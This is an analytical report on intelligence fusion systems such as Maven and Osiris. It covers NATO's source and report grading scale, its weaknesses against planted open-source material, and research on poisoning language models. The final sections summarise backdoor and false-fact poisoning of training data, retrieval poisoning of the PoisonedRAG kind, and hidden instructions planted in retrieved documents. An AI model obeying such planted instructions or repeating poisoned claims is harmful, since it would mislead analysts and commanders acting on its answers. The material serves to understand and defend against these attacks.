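# Grading Source Reliability When AI Fuses Open Data That Adversaries Can Poison

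## Intelligence fusion and its open sources

Intelligence fusion merges reports from many sources into one picture of a situation. A military headquarters may, for example, combine drone video, intercepted radio traffic, an informant's account and a newspaper article about the same event into a single account for the commander. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024), its manual on intelligence in military operations, describes this as blending material from several sources or agencies "into a coherent picture", and expects higher accuracy and confidence from the result. This assumes that different sources make different mistakes, so each can be used to check the others. Staffs long did the work by hand. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2016) still allowed for a paper log and a marked map, while noting that databases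 were taking over. A fusion system is software that does the merging, and the newest ones let an analyst type a question and get a written answer.

Much of the input to intelligence fusion is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from publicly available material such as news, social media and commercial imagery. Definitions vary slightly. The 2016 NATO doctrine also includes unclassified material with limited distribution. *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, covers both publicly and commercially available information, so a satellite image that anyone can buy counts as OSINT.

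American strategy now calls OSINT "the INT of first resort", according to *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, published by the CIA ("INT" is shorthand for a branch of intelligence collection). The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Defense OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* uses nearly the same phrase. Technology is part of the reason. *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits big data, cloud computing and now AI with opening up immense potential in public material, but adds that the agencies have yet to work out how to capture it. Ray Goswami (2026), in *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy*, estimates that Western services have collected around 90 percent of their raw product through public digital platforms since the late 2010s. The paper also gives a figure of 80 percent for the end of the Cold War, but that is a share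 of intelligence products, so the two figures do not show a trend. Neither measures how often a conclusion depended on public material.

Speed probably matters more than volume. Agencies write "current intelligence", the first reading of an event, within minutes, and secret reporting takes longer to obtain and vet. Ray Goswami argues that these first readings therefore rely mainly on open sources, at the point when analysts have the least time to check them. A service usually knows a good deal about where its own agent's report came from and who handled it, but it lacks this knowledge about a Telegram channel.

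In an invented case, a headquarters planning flights along a coast wants to know whether an air-defence battery, a unit with radars and missile launchers that can shoot down aircraft, is at a port there. The battery supposedly arrived on Monday night. On Tuesday, three websites, all less than a month old, report its arrival at a particular quay. On Wednesday, a long-established regional newspaper repeats their story and attributes it to "local media". On Thursday, a commercial satellite photographs the port, and the picture shows the quay empty.

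### One article's route through the system

Agencies publish little about how their systems work internally, so this section describes the general design rather than any one product.

Fusion begins with collection. On Tuesday morning the software copies the first website's article, stores it with its web address and the time, and translates it if needed. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA official, lists triage, translation and transcription among the agency's uses of AI. People cannot do this work at the necessary scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, a figure CSIS repeats in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

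Next, the software has to turn the article's prose into a claim that a database can hold. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, can do this. The resulting entry lists an air-defence battery, the port and quay, Monday night, and the website that reported it. This step can lose information. If the article said that a resident "thought" the trucks carried missiles, the entry may record only that they carried missiles.

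A person or a system has to judge the quality of each report. NATO staffs use a letter for the source's record and a number for how likely the report is to be true, giving a code such as B2. A three-week-old website has little record to judge.

The software also links the entry to others about the same place, time and equipment, so by Thursday the three articles, the newspaper story and the satellite picture are grouped under one event. NATO's doctrine calls this collation and puts it before grading, but software can redo both whenever a new report comes in. During linking, a fusion system either recognizes a copied story or counts it again. The doctrine warns that several agencies may re-transmit one source's report until it becomes "circular reporting", which happens much more easily on the web than in military message traffic.

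On Thursday the analyst asks whether there is an air-defence battery at the port. The language model cannot answer from its training, which ended before Monday, so the system runs a retrieval step to fetch stored documents for the model to use. In a common design, the software has already cut every document into passages and converted each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and gives the model perhaps five or ten of them along with the question.

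This search measures how closely a text matches the question. Its scores don't reflect whether the text is true unless the designers add something about sources. An article that names the port and contains the words "air-defence battery" will score well whether or not there is a battery. Unless the system can search images directly, the satellite picture reaches the model only through a caption, and "no vehicles visible at the quay" may well match the question less closely than four articles that mention a battery.

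Finally, the model writes its answer, with links to the passages it used, and an analyst reviews it before anyone acts. The answer will read just as smoothly whether its four supporting articles trace back to one author or to four. In 2016 NATO's doctrine described analysis and integration, the steps in which staff relate facts to one another and identify a pattern, as "almost totally based on human judgment". Software now takes part in those steps when it retrieves passages and drafts answers.

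### Systems in service

The best-known fusion system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to CSIS, it puts drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map, and computer-vision models mark possible targets for people to validate. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from this that it has roughly 80,000 now. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems.

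Language models came to Maven through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of its tools, Maven Threads, lets users run analyses on documents they upload, which is about the closest public descriptions come to explaining the retrieval step. The underlying model has been Anthropic's Claude. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, could not establish that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

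Most of the evidence that Maven works concerns speed and staffing. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That result is impressive, but it is little evidence of how Maven performs when an enemy has written some of the inputs.

NATO has its own version, under a contract that DefenseScoop dates to 25 March 2025. NATO (2026) announced that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It runs on the alliance's classified network and can work with any AI model, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral. Its director, Colonel Arnel David, explained the need for it in a speech by saying "We're drowning with data", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. A British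 admiral quoted by Janes urged care over how the system goes about "pouring data in and pulling data out".

The clearest example for open sources is Osiris, the CIA's tool for the whole American intelligence community, which applies generative AI to public and commercial material. ExecutiveGov quotes Randy Nixon, who directed the CIA's Open-Source Enterprise, on its two main features, which let analysts see the original source and get sourced answers to their questions. In an interview with SecurityWeek, the CIA's technology chief called Osiris "an absolute home run".

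Official documents discuss citation in some detail. The British manual states that references to sources make a fused product easier to audit. In the United States, ODNI has issued a standard for citing public and commercial information. One of its advisers told GovCIO Media & Research, for *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, that the standard lets analysts cite an AI system's judgments and scores along with how the system arrived at them. But a citation identifies a report without showing whether it is reliable, so an answer about the port could cite all three websites correctly and still be wrong.

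The public descriptions of these systems contain almost nothing about grading sources. CSIS does not say which of Maven's feeds are public. NATO's announcement covers security accreditation, which concerns whether the system may run on a classified network, not whether the material inside it is true. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether a grade such as B2 stays attached to a claim until it reaches the language model, whether retrieval favours better sources, or whether the software merges copies of one story before counting them.

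### What the adversary controls

The threat here is an adversary who controls some of the public content that a fusion system collects, but not the system itself. This adversary can register websites, run social media accounts, write articles for a search to find, and forge documents and photographs. Ray Goswami adds false position data to the list, including the signals that flight-tracking sites use to plot aircraft. The adversary cannot edit the database, change the grades, alter the language model's code or tamper with the satellite company's archive. An intruder or a disloyal insider could do those things, but they call for different defences, mainly computer security and vetting.

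An adversary cannot change a satellite image, but it can change what the satellite photographs by using covers, decoys or well-timed movements. The British manual sums up deception as "hide the real and show the false", and open sources allow an adversary to do both.

Data poisoning is the planting of material to make an AI system give wrong outputs. It can work through training, if the model learns from the planted text, or through retrieval, if the system fetches that text when someone asks a question. Retrieval is quicker for the attacker because a new article can affect answers within days, without retraining. Several governments have already run planting campaigns of various kinds. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy. American officials quoted by Tucker (2026),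 in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, expect AI to make an already murky information environment worse.

Analysts developed most of their habits for handling bad information in response to noise and honest error. Noise is material irrelevant to the question, such as the port's ferry timetable or a thousand posts about the weather. It buries useful reports, but better search largely solves that problem. Honest error occurs when a resident mistakes a crane for a missile launcher or a translator picks the wrong word. Because nobody steers these errors toward a particular conclusion, three people who err separately will rarely report the same unit at the same quay on the same night. Agreement among three separate reports is therefore some evidence that they are right.

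That reasoning fails when a report is planted, because its author chooses the claim, the wording, the timing and the number of copies, and can choose the claim that the headquarters is most likely to act on. The author can then create agreement by setting up another website. Honest sources can also spread the falsehood. If the battery story is false, the regional newspaper may still have copied it in good faith, and the newspaper's long record would still be genuine.

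Adversaries also adapt planted material to defences, whereas noise and honest error do not change in response. If a filter starts to mark down new websites, for example, an adversary can buy an old one.

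## How the NATO system grades a source and a report

A code such as B2 on a NATO report grades the source with a letter from A to F and the report with a number from 1 to 6. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the scale during the Second World War, which is why many people still call it the Admiralty Code. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) give this history in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, a study of how analysts read the codes.

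NATO's standardization agreements, known as STANAGs, define each grade. The table paraphrases the STANAG 2022 criteria as Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues reproduce them in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*. The passages that Kelly and colleagues quote from STANAG 2511, a 2003 agreement, have nearly the same wording.

| Letter | Record of the source | Number | Standing of the report |
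|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | Tried and trusted; staff can depend on it | 1, confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the information on file |
| B, usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases | 2, probably true | No guarantee of a different source, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| C, fairly reliable | Occasional past use, which supports some confidence | 3, possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
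| D, not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right | 4, doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| E, unreliable | Past use has shown that it deserves no confidence | 5, improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| F, reliability cannot be judged | No past use | 6, truth cannot be judged | No basis for comparison |

The grader chooses the letter by looking at what the source has reported before, and the number by comparing the new report with what the headquarters already has on file. A report that fits several earlier ones, from an informant with a good but imperfect history, would get a B2.

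The main difference between a 1 and a 2 is independence, meaning that two sources did not get a claim from each other or from a common origin. A report gets a 1 only if the grader can say "with certainty" that it comes from a different source than the existing information. Otherwise, it can be graded no higher than a 2, however many other reports agree with it.

Definitions of the grades vary. In Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, a 4 means that the claim is possible but nobody has any other information about it. Under the STANAG wording, the same claim could get a 3 because it conflicts with nothing. Ulicny and colleagues also describe JC3IEDM, a data format for exchanging information between allied command systems, in which a D source is right less than 70 percent of the time. A website that is right 60 percent of the time would be a D in that format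 and probably a C under the STANAG.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, a companion to the alliance's general intelligence doctrine, has another slightly different version of the scale. The ratification draft of its Edition B calls a 1 "completely credible" instead of "confirmed by other sources", and it lists the labels without criteria. A grader who had only that table would not learn that a 1 depends on a separate origin. The letter describes the "collection capability", a term that suits a radar better than a website. Read literally, the term could even mean the team that found the web page, in which case a planted article could get a high grade because that team has an excellent record.

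Edition B came out in June 2016, and standards catalogues conflict on whether it is still in force. One marks the document as inactive, while another lists as current the agreement through which NATO members adopted it. A newer edition may therefore exist, but Kelly and her co-authors still used the 2016 grades in their 2025 experiments.

### Two separate judgments

NATO tells graders to rate the source and the report separately, so that neither rating influences the other, because a good source can be mistaken and a poor one can be right. Codes such as A5 and E1 exist for those cases. This separation is also the scale's most useful feature against planted material. The regional newspaper in the port example may well deserve a B for its long record, but a grader who follows the rule can still give its story about the air-defence battery a 4 or a 5. If the B led the grader to give the story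 a better number, readers would lose that warning.

NATO adds that the grader should consider whether the source had access to what it reports. A newspaper with no reporter at the port had little access. The same document deals with deception only at a later step, interpretation, where analysts should weigh a source's motives and treat the information with caution. None of the letters stands for a hostile source, so E covers both sources that lie and sources that are merely incompetent.

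F means that the grader has no basis for judging the source, and 6 means the same for the report. So F does not rank below E, and 6 does not rank below 5, and a source graded F may be excellent.

### What graders do with the scale

The best-known data come from US Army field exercises that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. According to Icard, 608 of the 695 reports that carried both grades, or 87 percent, had matching ones (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone accounted for 518. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible codes. If F and 6 count as the lowest grades, the source was graded higher than its report in 75 cases and lower in only 12. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, notes that fewer than half of the reports processed in the exercise carried any grades.

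The diagonal is weaker evidence than it looks for Icard's conclusion that officers mix up the two halves. Reliable sources mostly report true things, so a grader who judged each half only on its own evidence would still produce many A1s and B2s. The number of B2s is harder to explain this way. Three-quarters of all reports got that code, so busy officers were probably using it as a default. Kelly and colleagues also cite 1978 research by Miron, Patten and Halpin suggesting that graders may use the letter as a cue for the number but not the other way round. If so, an adversary would benefit from getting its story into a respected outlet, because the outlet's good letter could improve the story's number.

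Baker and Mace then tested officers on an intelligence course against model answers prepared by the school. According to Samet, the officers departed from the model answer about 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent of the time on the number, which is the part of the grade that should flag a false report from a decent source. Giving the officers a flow diagram of simple questions produced no improvement.

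Samet then held two sessions, two weeks apart, with 37 Army captains who were close to finishing the Military Intelligence Officers Career Course. Samet had excluded another 12 for incoherent answers, so the results probably overstate the average officer's performance. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted half of each code. Given the letter, they estimated the chance of each possible number, and later they did the reverse.

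Ten of the 37 gave every number the same one-in-six chance regardless of the letter. The other 27 expected the number to match the letter. For a C source, they thought a 3 was most likely, and a 2 more likely than a 1. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments separately.

The rule concerns how a grader should work. It does not imply that good sources and true reports are unrelated, so the other captains' answers don't show that they misunderstood it. The ten captains' answers implied that a completely reliable source is as likely to send an improbable report as a confirmed one. Samet thought the majority's expectation quite reasonable, because when nothing else is known about a report, the best estimate of its truth is the record of its source. This makes the scale awkward to use, because a strict grader has to leave the source out of the number,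 and the reader then has to work out how to take it into account.

In the same task, the 27 officers treated an F source, one that nobody could judge, as a bad one. They put the chance of a 4 or 5 at 40 percent and the chance of a 1 or 2 at only 20 percent. That assumption is useful when the source is a three-week-old website that an adversary set up, but not when it is a dock worker who opened an account that morning because missile launchers were driving past.

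### What a code means to its reader

In another task, the captains imagined a report that an enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the probability of the attack for each code. Samet left out F and 6 on the ground that no number could express them. These are the average answers over both sessions:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
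| **2** | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| **3** | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **4** | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| **5** | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Changing the number by one step moved the estimate about as much as changing the letter by two. The captains believed a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1, 0.75) far more readily than an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5, 0.38). In a series of 100 choices, they were told that one of two camps was certain to be attacked. Each camp had a report pointing to it, one with the better letter and the other with the better number. The captains chose the camp with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

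The captains agreed closely on the order of the 25 codes but much less on the probability each implied. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", each judged on its own, ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. So two officers could see the same C3 rating and disagree about whether the event was more likely to happen than not.

These figures record what officers believed the codes meant. Neither Samet nor the later experimenters checked what share of reports graded B2 turned out to be true, which would be more useful to a commander.

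*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two small experiments with 57 intelligence analysts. The analysts saw some codes twice and estimated each time how likely the information was to be accurate. Their estimates shifted more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they agreed, as in A1 or E5. That would be a problem for using the scale against deception, because a reliable source that passes on false information should receive a conflicting code.

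A team with three of the same authors has since cast doubt on that result. Kelly and colleagues recruited 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and gave each one six codes with no report attached. The analysts used a 100-point slider to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They gave every rating twice except the one for trustworthiness. A second experiment gave the same task to 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, few of whom had come across the scales.

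The 2023 scoring rule tended to give smaller errors to pairs of answers near the ends of the scale, which is where people put A1 and E5. Kelly's team instead used a rule that mildly penalizes extreme answers. Under this rule, the analysts were most consistent on codes with a moderate mismatch, such as A3, and least consistent on matching codes. The public was also most consistent on the moderate codes. When the team rescored the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for moderate mismatches, 0.23 for strong ones and 0.30 for matching codes.

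Each rule favours some region of the scale, so neither gives a clean test, and the results do not show that conflicting codes are easy to read. The researchers therefore also compared codes that people place in the middle, where the bias should matter less. In the 2023 data, analysts were steadier on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 was not significant. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

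The new experiments also weaken Samet's finding that the number dominates. Analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They showed no such difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3, and the public showed none in any pair. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts preferred the code with the better source in all three pairs.

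This may be partly because Samet gave officers a concrete attack to consider, while Kelly's participants saw only codes. The wording of the question clearly matters too. If a fusion system asks a reviewer "is this trustworthy?", the reviewer may rely on the newspaper's long record, whereas "is this accurate?" would draw more attention to the story itself. Accuracy seems the better thing to ask about, because that rating also most consistently predicted whether participants would use the information.

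### The port reports, graded twice

Suppose the staff in the port example grade by the STANAG criteria, and nothing they know about the battery rules out a visit to the port. The first website's article on Tuesday gets an F3, because the site has no record and its claim conflicts with nothing they know. When the other two articles arrive, a staff that assumes the three sites are independent will treat the articles as confirming one another and regrade all three as F1. On Wednesday the newspaper, with its long record, gets a B1, which Samet's captains would have put at 0.92.

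On Thursday a satellite picture arrives showing an empty quay. The company's images have been dependable, so the source gets an A. But the picture tends to conflict with four reports on file, and under the criteria that makes it a 4. The captains valued an A4 at 0.55, so the one item the adversary could not have written gets the lowest number.

Now suppose the staff discovers that one person wrote all three articles. They then count as a single report, graded F3. The newspaper had no access of its own and cites only "local media", so its story confirms nothing and should carry the same F3 grade as its origin. The satellite picture now conflicts with one unconfirmed claim from an unknown source rather than with an established fact, so A3 would be a fair grade for it. The staff might then lower the battery story to a 4.

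| Report | Websites taken as independent | Websites traced to one author |
|---|---|---|
| Three website articles | F1 each | One F3 between them |
| Newspaper story | B1 | F3 |
| Satellite picture of an empty quay | A4 | A3 |

The picture is inconclusive because a truck-mounted battery could have arrived on Monday and left by Thursday. The grades in the second column leave that possibility open, as they should.

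The two columns differ only in the staff's belief about who wrote the articles, and the code has no place to record that belief. An officer at another headquarters who sees only "B1" cannot tell which reports confirmed the information or whether anybody checked where they came from. Because the criteria compare each report with earlier ones, whoever publishes first also helps decide what counts as a contradiction. Staff can correct for this by regrading old reports, but only if they suspect a problem.

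### Where open sources strain the scale

Ulicny and colleagues argue that the criteria assume a fairly small set of sources whose records a staff can follow, with new sources supplying only a little of the information. On open networks, new sources may supply most of it. They point out that if every item is graded F6, nothing can be inferred from any of them. They also think it is unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect, since most people are comfortable making indirect estimates about a source they have not used before.

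An adversary can avoid an E by abandoning each website after one false story, because a source needs a history of failure to earn that grade. Each new website starts again at F. A more patient adversary could aim for a B by publishing accurate but trivial news for a year. The STANAG criteria offer little protection against this, because they judge a source on whether its statements were true and ignore how much was at stake. Ulicny's team gives the example of one source who correctly says that a man is in a café and another who correctly says that an army is preparing to invade. On those statements alone, the criteria would rate the two as equally reliable. Samet suggested keeping separate ratings for different kinds of information from the same source, which would help because a good record on ferry delays would then count for little when the source reported on missiles.

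An established outlet creates a different difficulty. Its letter describes its past work, most of which its own reporters may have done, but a story it copied is only as reliable as the original source. The relevant consideration in NATO's doctrine is access, and a grader who applies it will check the websites the newspaper copied from. That takes time and some knowledge of the local press. A grader who skips this step gives the newspaper a B for its reputation, and the code doesn't reveal the mistake.

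The most serious weakness is in grade 1. In 1975 Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable item. The criteria don't settle this, because such a report meets the condition for a 1 by coming from several sources and the condition for a 5 by contradicting what the staff already believed. The experiment did not test this case, but the captains' average of 0.75 for an E1 suggests that an adversary could get a false report believed by planting it on several unreliable websites, if a grader let them confirm one another.

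The STANAG wording would prevent most of this if graders applied it literally, since a 1 requires certainty about origin. But few people can be certain who wrote an anonymous web page, so open sources would get hardly any 1s. In practice, graders can apply the standard more loosely. JC3IEDM defines the top three numbers as confirmation by three, two or one independent sources, which makes it natural to count reports. Ulicny's team suggests a rule that raises two A2 reports of the same statement to A1. But a 2 means the staff cannot guarantee that the report's source is independent, and a second such report doesn't provide that guarantee. The upgrade is therefore safe only if someone has since traced the origins of both reports. The codes also give no way to calculate how much a copied report should change a probability.

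Graders in different places will also differ for innocent reasons. The number depends on previous reports, and as Ulicny and colleagues note, two intelligence officers in different areas may have different reports on file. One headquarters could grade the battery story a 3, while another that had photographed the same battery in an inland garrison on Monday could grade it a 5. Their common superior would have to reconcile the two grades, perhaps without seeing either file.

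### Proposed replacements

Some researchers want to keep both halves of the grade but fix how they combine. In Icard's proposal, the credibility number sets how strongly the officer first believes the message. Each reliability letter is then an operation that revises this belief, producing a single revised credibility score. Icard uses belief revision, a branch of logic about how new information should change what someone already accepts, so the officer never has to supply probabilities.

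The support for this is that it matches what officers do. It gives priority to the number, as Samet's captains did, and when Icard groups each set of grades into three levels, the nine resulting scores fall in the same order as an earlier ranking of message types. But matching a habit is weak support if the habit is bad, and the experiments by Kelly's team suggest that the priority is less general than it seemed in 1975. No test in the paper shows that the revised scores track the truth better than the old codes.

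Another candidate is the grid of nine types described by Kelly and colleagues, in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. Some evidence supports a smaller grid. Officers in the 1968 exercises used only 15 of the 36 codes, and people tend to sort words like "possibly" and "doubtful" into a few broad groups. The grid could help with planted material because it separates an honest newspaper that copied a false story from the website that invented it. However, the grader has to say whether the content is true, which is usually what the headquarters is trying to find out. I would expect graders to choose "indeterminate" most often. Kelly's team recommends testing the grid against the Admiralty Code, and also mentions two simpler aids, a standard list of questions for graders and the pooling of several people's judgments.

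Samet wanted to replace the pair of grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything available to the grader, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured some kind of single scale. NATO analysts had already proposed numbers in a 1970 letter, arguing that they would suit automated systems and mean the same thing in every language. The case against words is strong because people interpret them so differently. In an experiment by Johnson, reported by Icard, officers read "probable" as anything from 0.10 to 0.99 and "improbable" as anything from 0 to 0.70. A single number also leaves no doubt about how to combine the letter and digit, because the grader has already combined them.

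The hard part is assigning accurate probabilities. Samet expected "formidable problems" in training people so that about 70 percent of the reports they rate at 70 percent turn out to be true. That training needs feedback on outcomes, which intelligence staffs often receive late or never. Open sources add another problem. If the staff learn a month later that one website belonged to an adversary, they will need to find every report that came from it and lower each probability, and a bare 0.7 does not show how much it depended on the source. Samet proposed keeping a separate, regularly updated record of each source's reliability, which could also serve as the estimate for a report when nothing else is known. That record is still empty for three websites less than a month old.

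## How adversaries plant false material in open data

Planted text can also affect a fusion system's answers by carrying hidden instructions to the AI that reads it. Text planted in training data changes the model itself, and text planted in retrieved sources changes the evidence it receives. Hidden instructions change the model's task, so it may do something other than answer from the evidence.

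| Route | How long it lasts | What an adversary could plant in the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | A false claim about where this coast's batteries normally sit |
| Retrieval | As long as the document stays in the database | The three websites' articles |
| Hidden instructions | As long as the document stays in the database | A line telling the model to ignore satellite captions |

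The battery story is too recent to be in the model's training data. Training data is a better place to plant falsehoods about facts that change slowly and that analysts rarely look up, such as the range of a missile.

### Text that enters training data

Developers build a language model in two main stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. In a shorter stage called fine-tuning, they then train it on selected examples to turn it into an assistant that follows requests. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the pretraining data if the developer's software collects the page and its filters let it through.

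Earlier experiments generally assumed that an adversary controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens, more than all but a few adversaries could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each pairing a trigger phrase with random gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the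 model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, although further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

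This result is worrying, but planting a trigger that produces gibberish is much easier than planting a false belief. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document teaches the model a different response to it. A false claim about a missile's range has to compete with everything true written about the missile, and the model has to repeat it when analysts ask in their own words, without a trigger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning. Anthropic's summary describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes" and leaves open whether the finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

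*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to think that harder behaviours need more planted text. In its tests, a trigger makes a model do something harmful while acting on a user's behalf. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion training tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 tries on 20 percent of prompts, even after fine-tuning. At 0.01 and 0.0005 percent, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. The lowest rate is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents contained. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are rough.

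In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could get text into training data through public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then added comments to saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools used for an open model. About 72 percent of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training data.

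At that rate, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant material on 250, which automated commenting could manage. The real number is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out spam protection that sites apply when a comment arrives. Comments also complicate source grading, because a comment under the regional newspaper's story sits at the newspaper's web address, and software that grades by address would give it the newspaper's B.

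Graf's team planted opinions as well as gibberish. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and the team measured how often the trained model rated a sentence favouring that company as more likely than one favouring its rival. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text at 0.01 percent of the training data raised this share by about 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the increase was only 3 points. The smallest model kept a larger part of the effect, so larger models seem easier to defend here, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

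Some developers have a model rephrase web text before training on it. In the team's tests, this removed the gibberish attack but left the meaning of about two-thirds of planted claims intact.

The amount of false text needed to make a model believe a false claim probably depends on how much true text exists on the subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models that continued training on mixtures of true and false statements gave the false answer more than 55 percent of the time once 90 to 100 percent of the relevant data was false. The shift was abrupt, after long stretches in which adding false text made little difference. An adversary could write 90 percent of the web's text about one quay at a minor port in an afternoon, but nobody is going to write that share of the text about Boeing.

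Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight models 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as a wrong capital for a country, and compared them with models that had seen true statements instead. On direct questions, the poisoned models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a city in a guessing game, the false capital's share rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. Direct questions can therefore overstate the damage that planted facts do.

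The reverse also happened after a smaller dose. One model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but 26 of the 63 games in which its choice flipped to the false capital came from those 15 cases. An agency that checked the model by asking it for the capital would have found nothing wrong in any of them.

The other experiment used real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.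 The claim appeared in seven of nine answers to requests for a public briefing, which is close to what an intelligence staff would ask for.

The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text in that experiment, far more than an adversary could achieve on the whole web. The figure is more realistic for an organisation that trains a finished model further on its own collection of open sources, because any material in that collection written by adversaries would make up a much larger share of the training text.

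### Text fetched when someone asks a question

Researchers have studied the retrieval route heavily since *PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from fetched documents. The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts to a database of millions. The system gave the chosen answer 90 percent of the time. Each planted text had to match the question closely enough for the system to fetch it, and then lead the model to the wrong answer. A large database offers little protection, because if the system fetches five passages, the planted texts may be all that the model sees.

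*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) contends that this attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those fetched. That seems too strong. Later researchers repeated the attack with one planted text per question and a system that fetched five passages, and it succeeded on 29 to 71 percent of questions, depending on the model and the question set. For some of those questions, the search may have found few passages with the correct answer. Still, the claim points to the right vulnerability, because an adversary does best on subjects that few people have written about.

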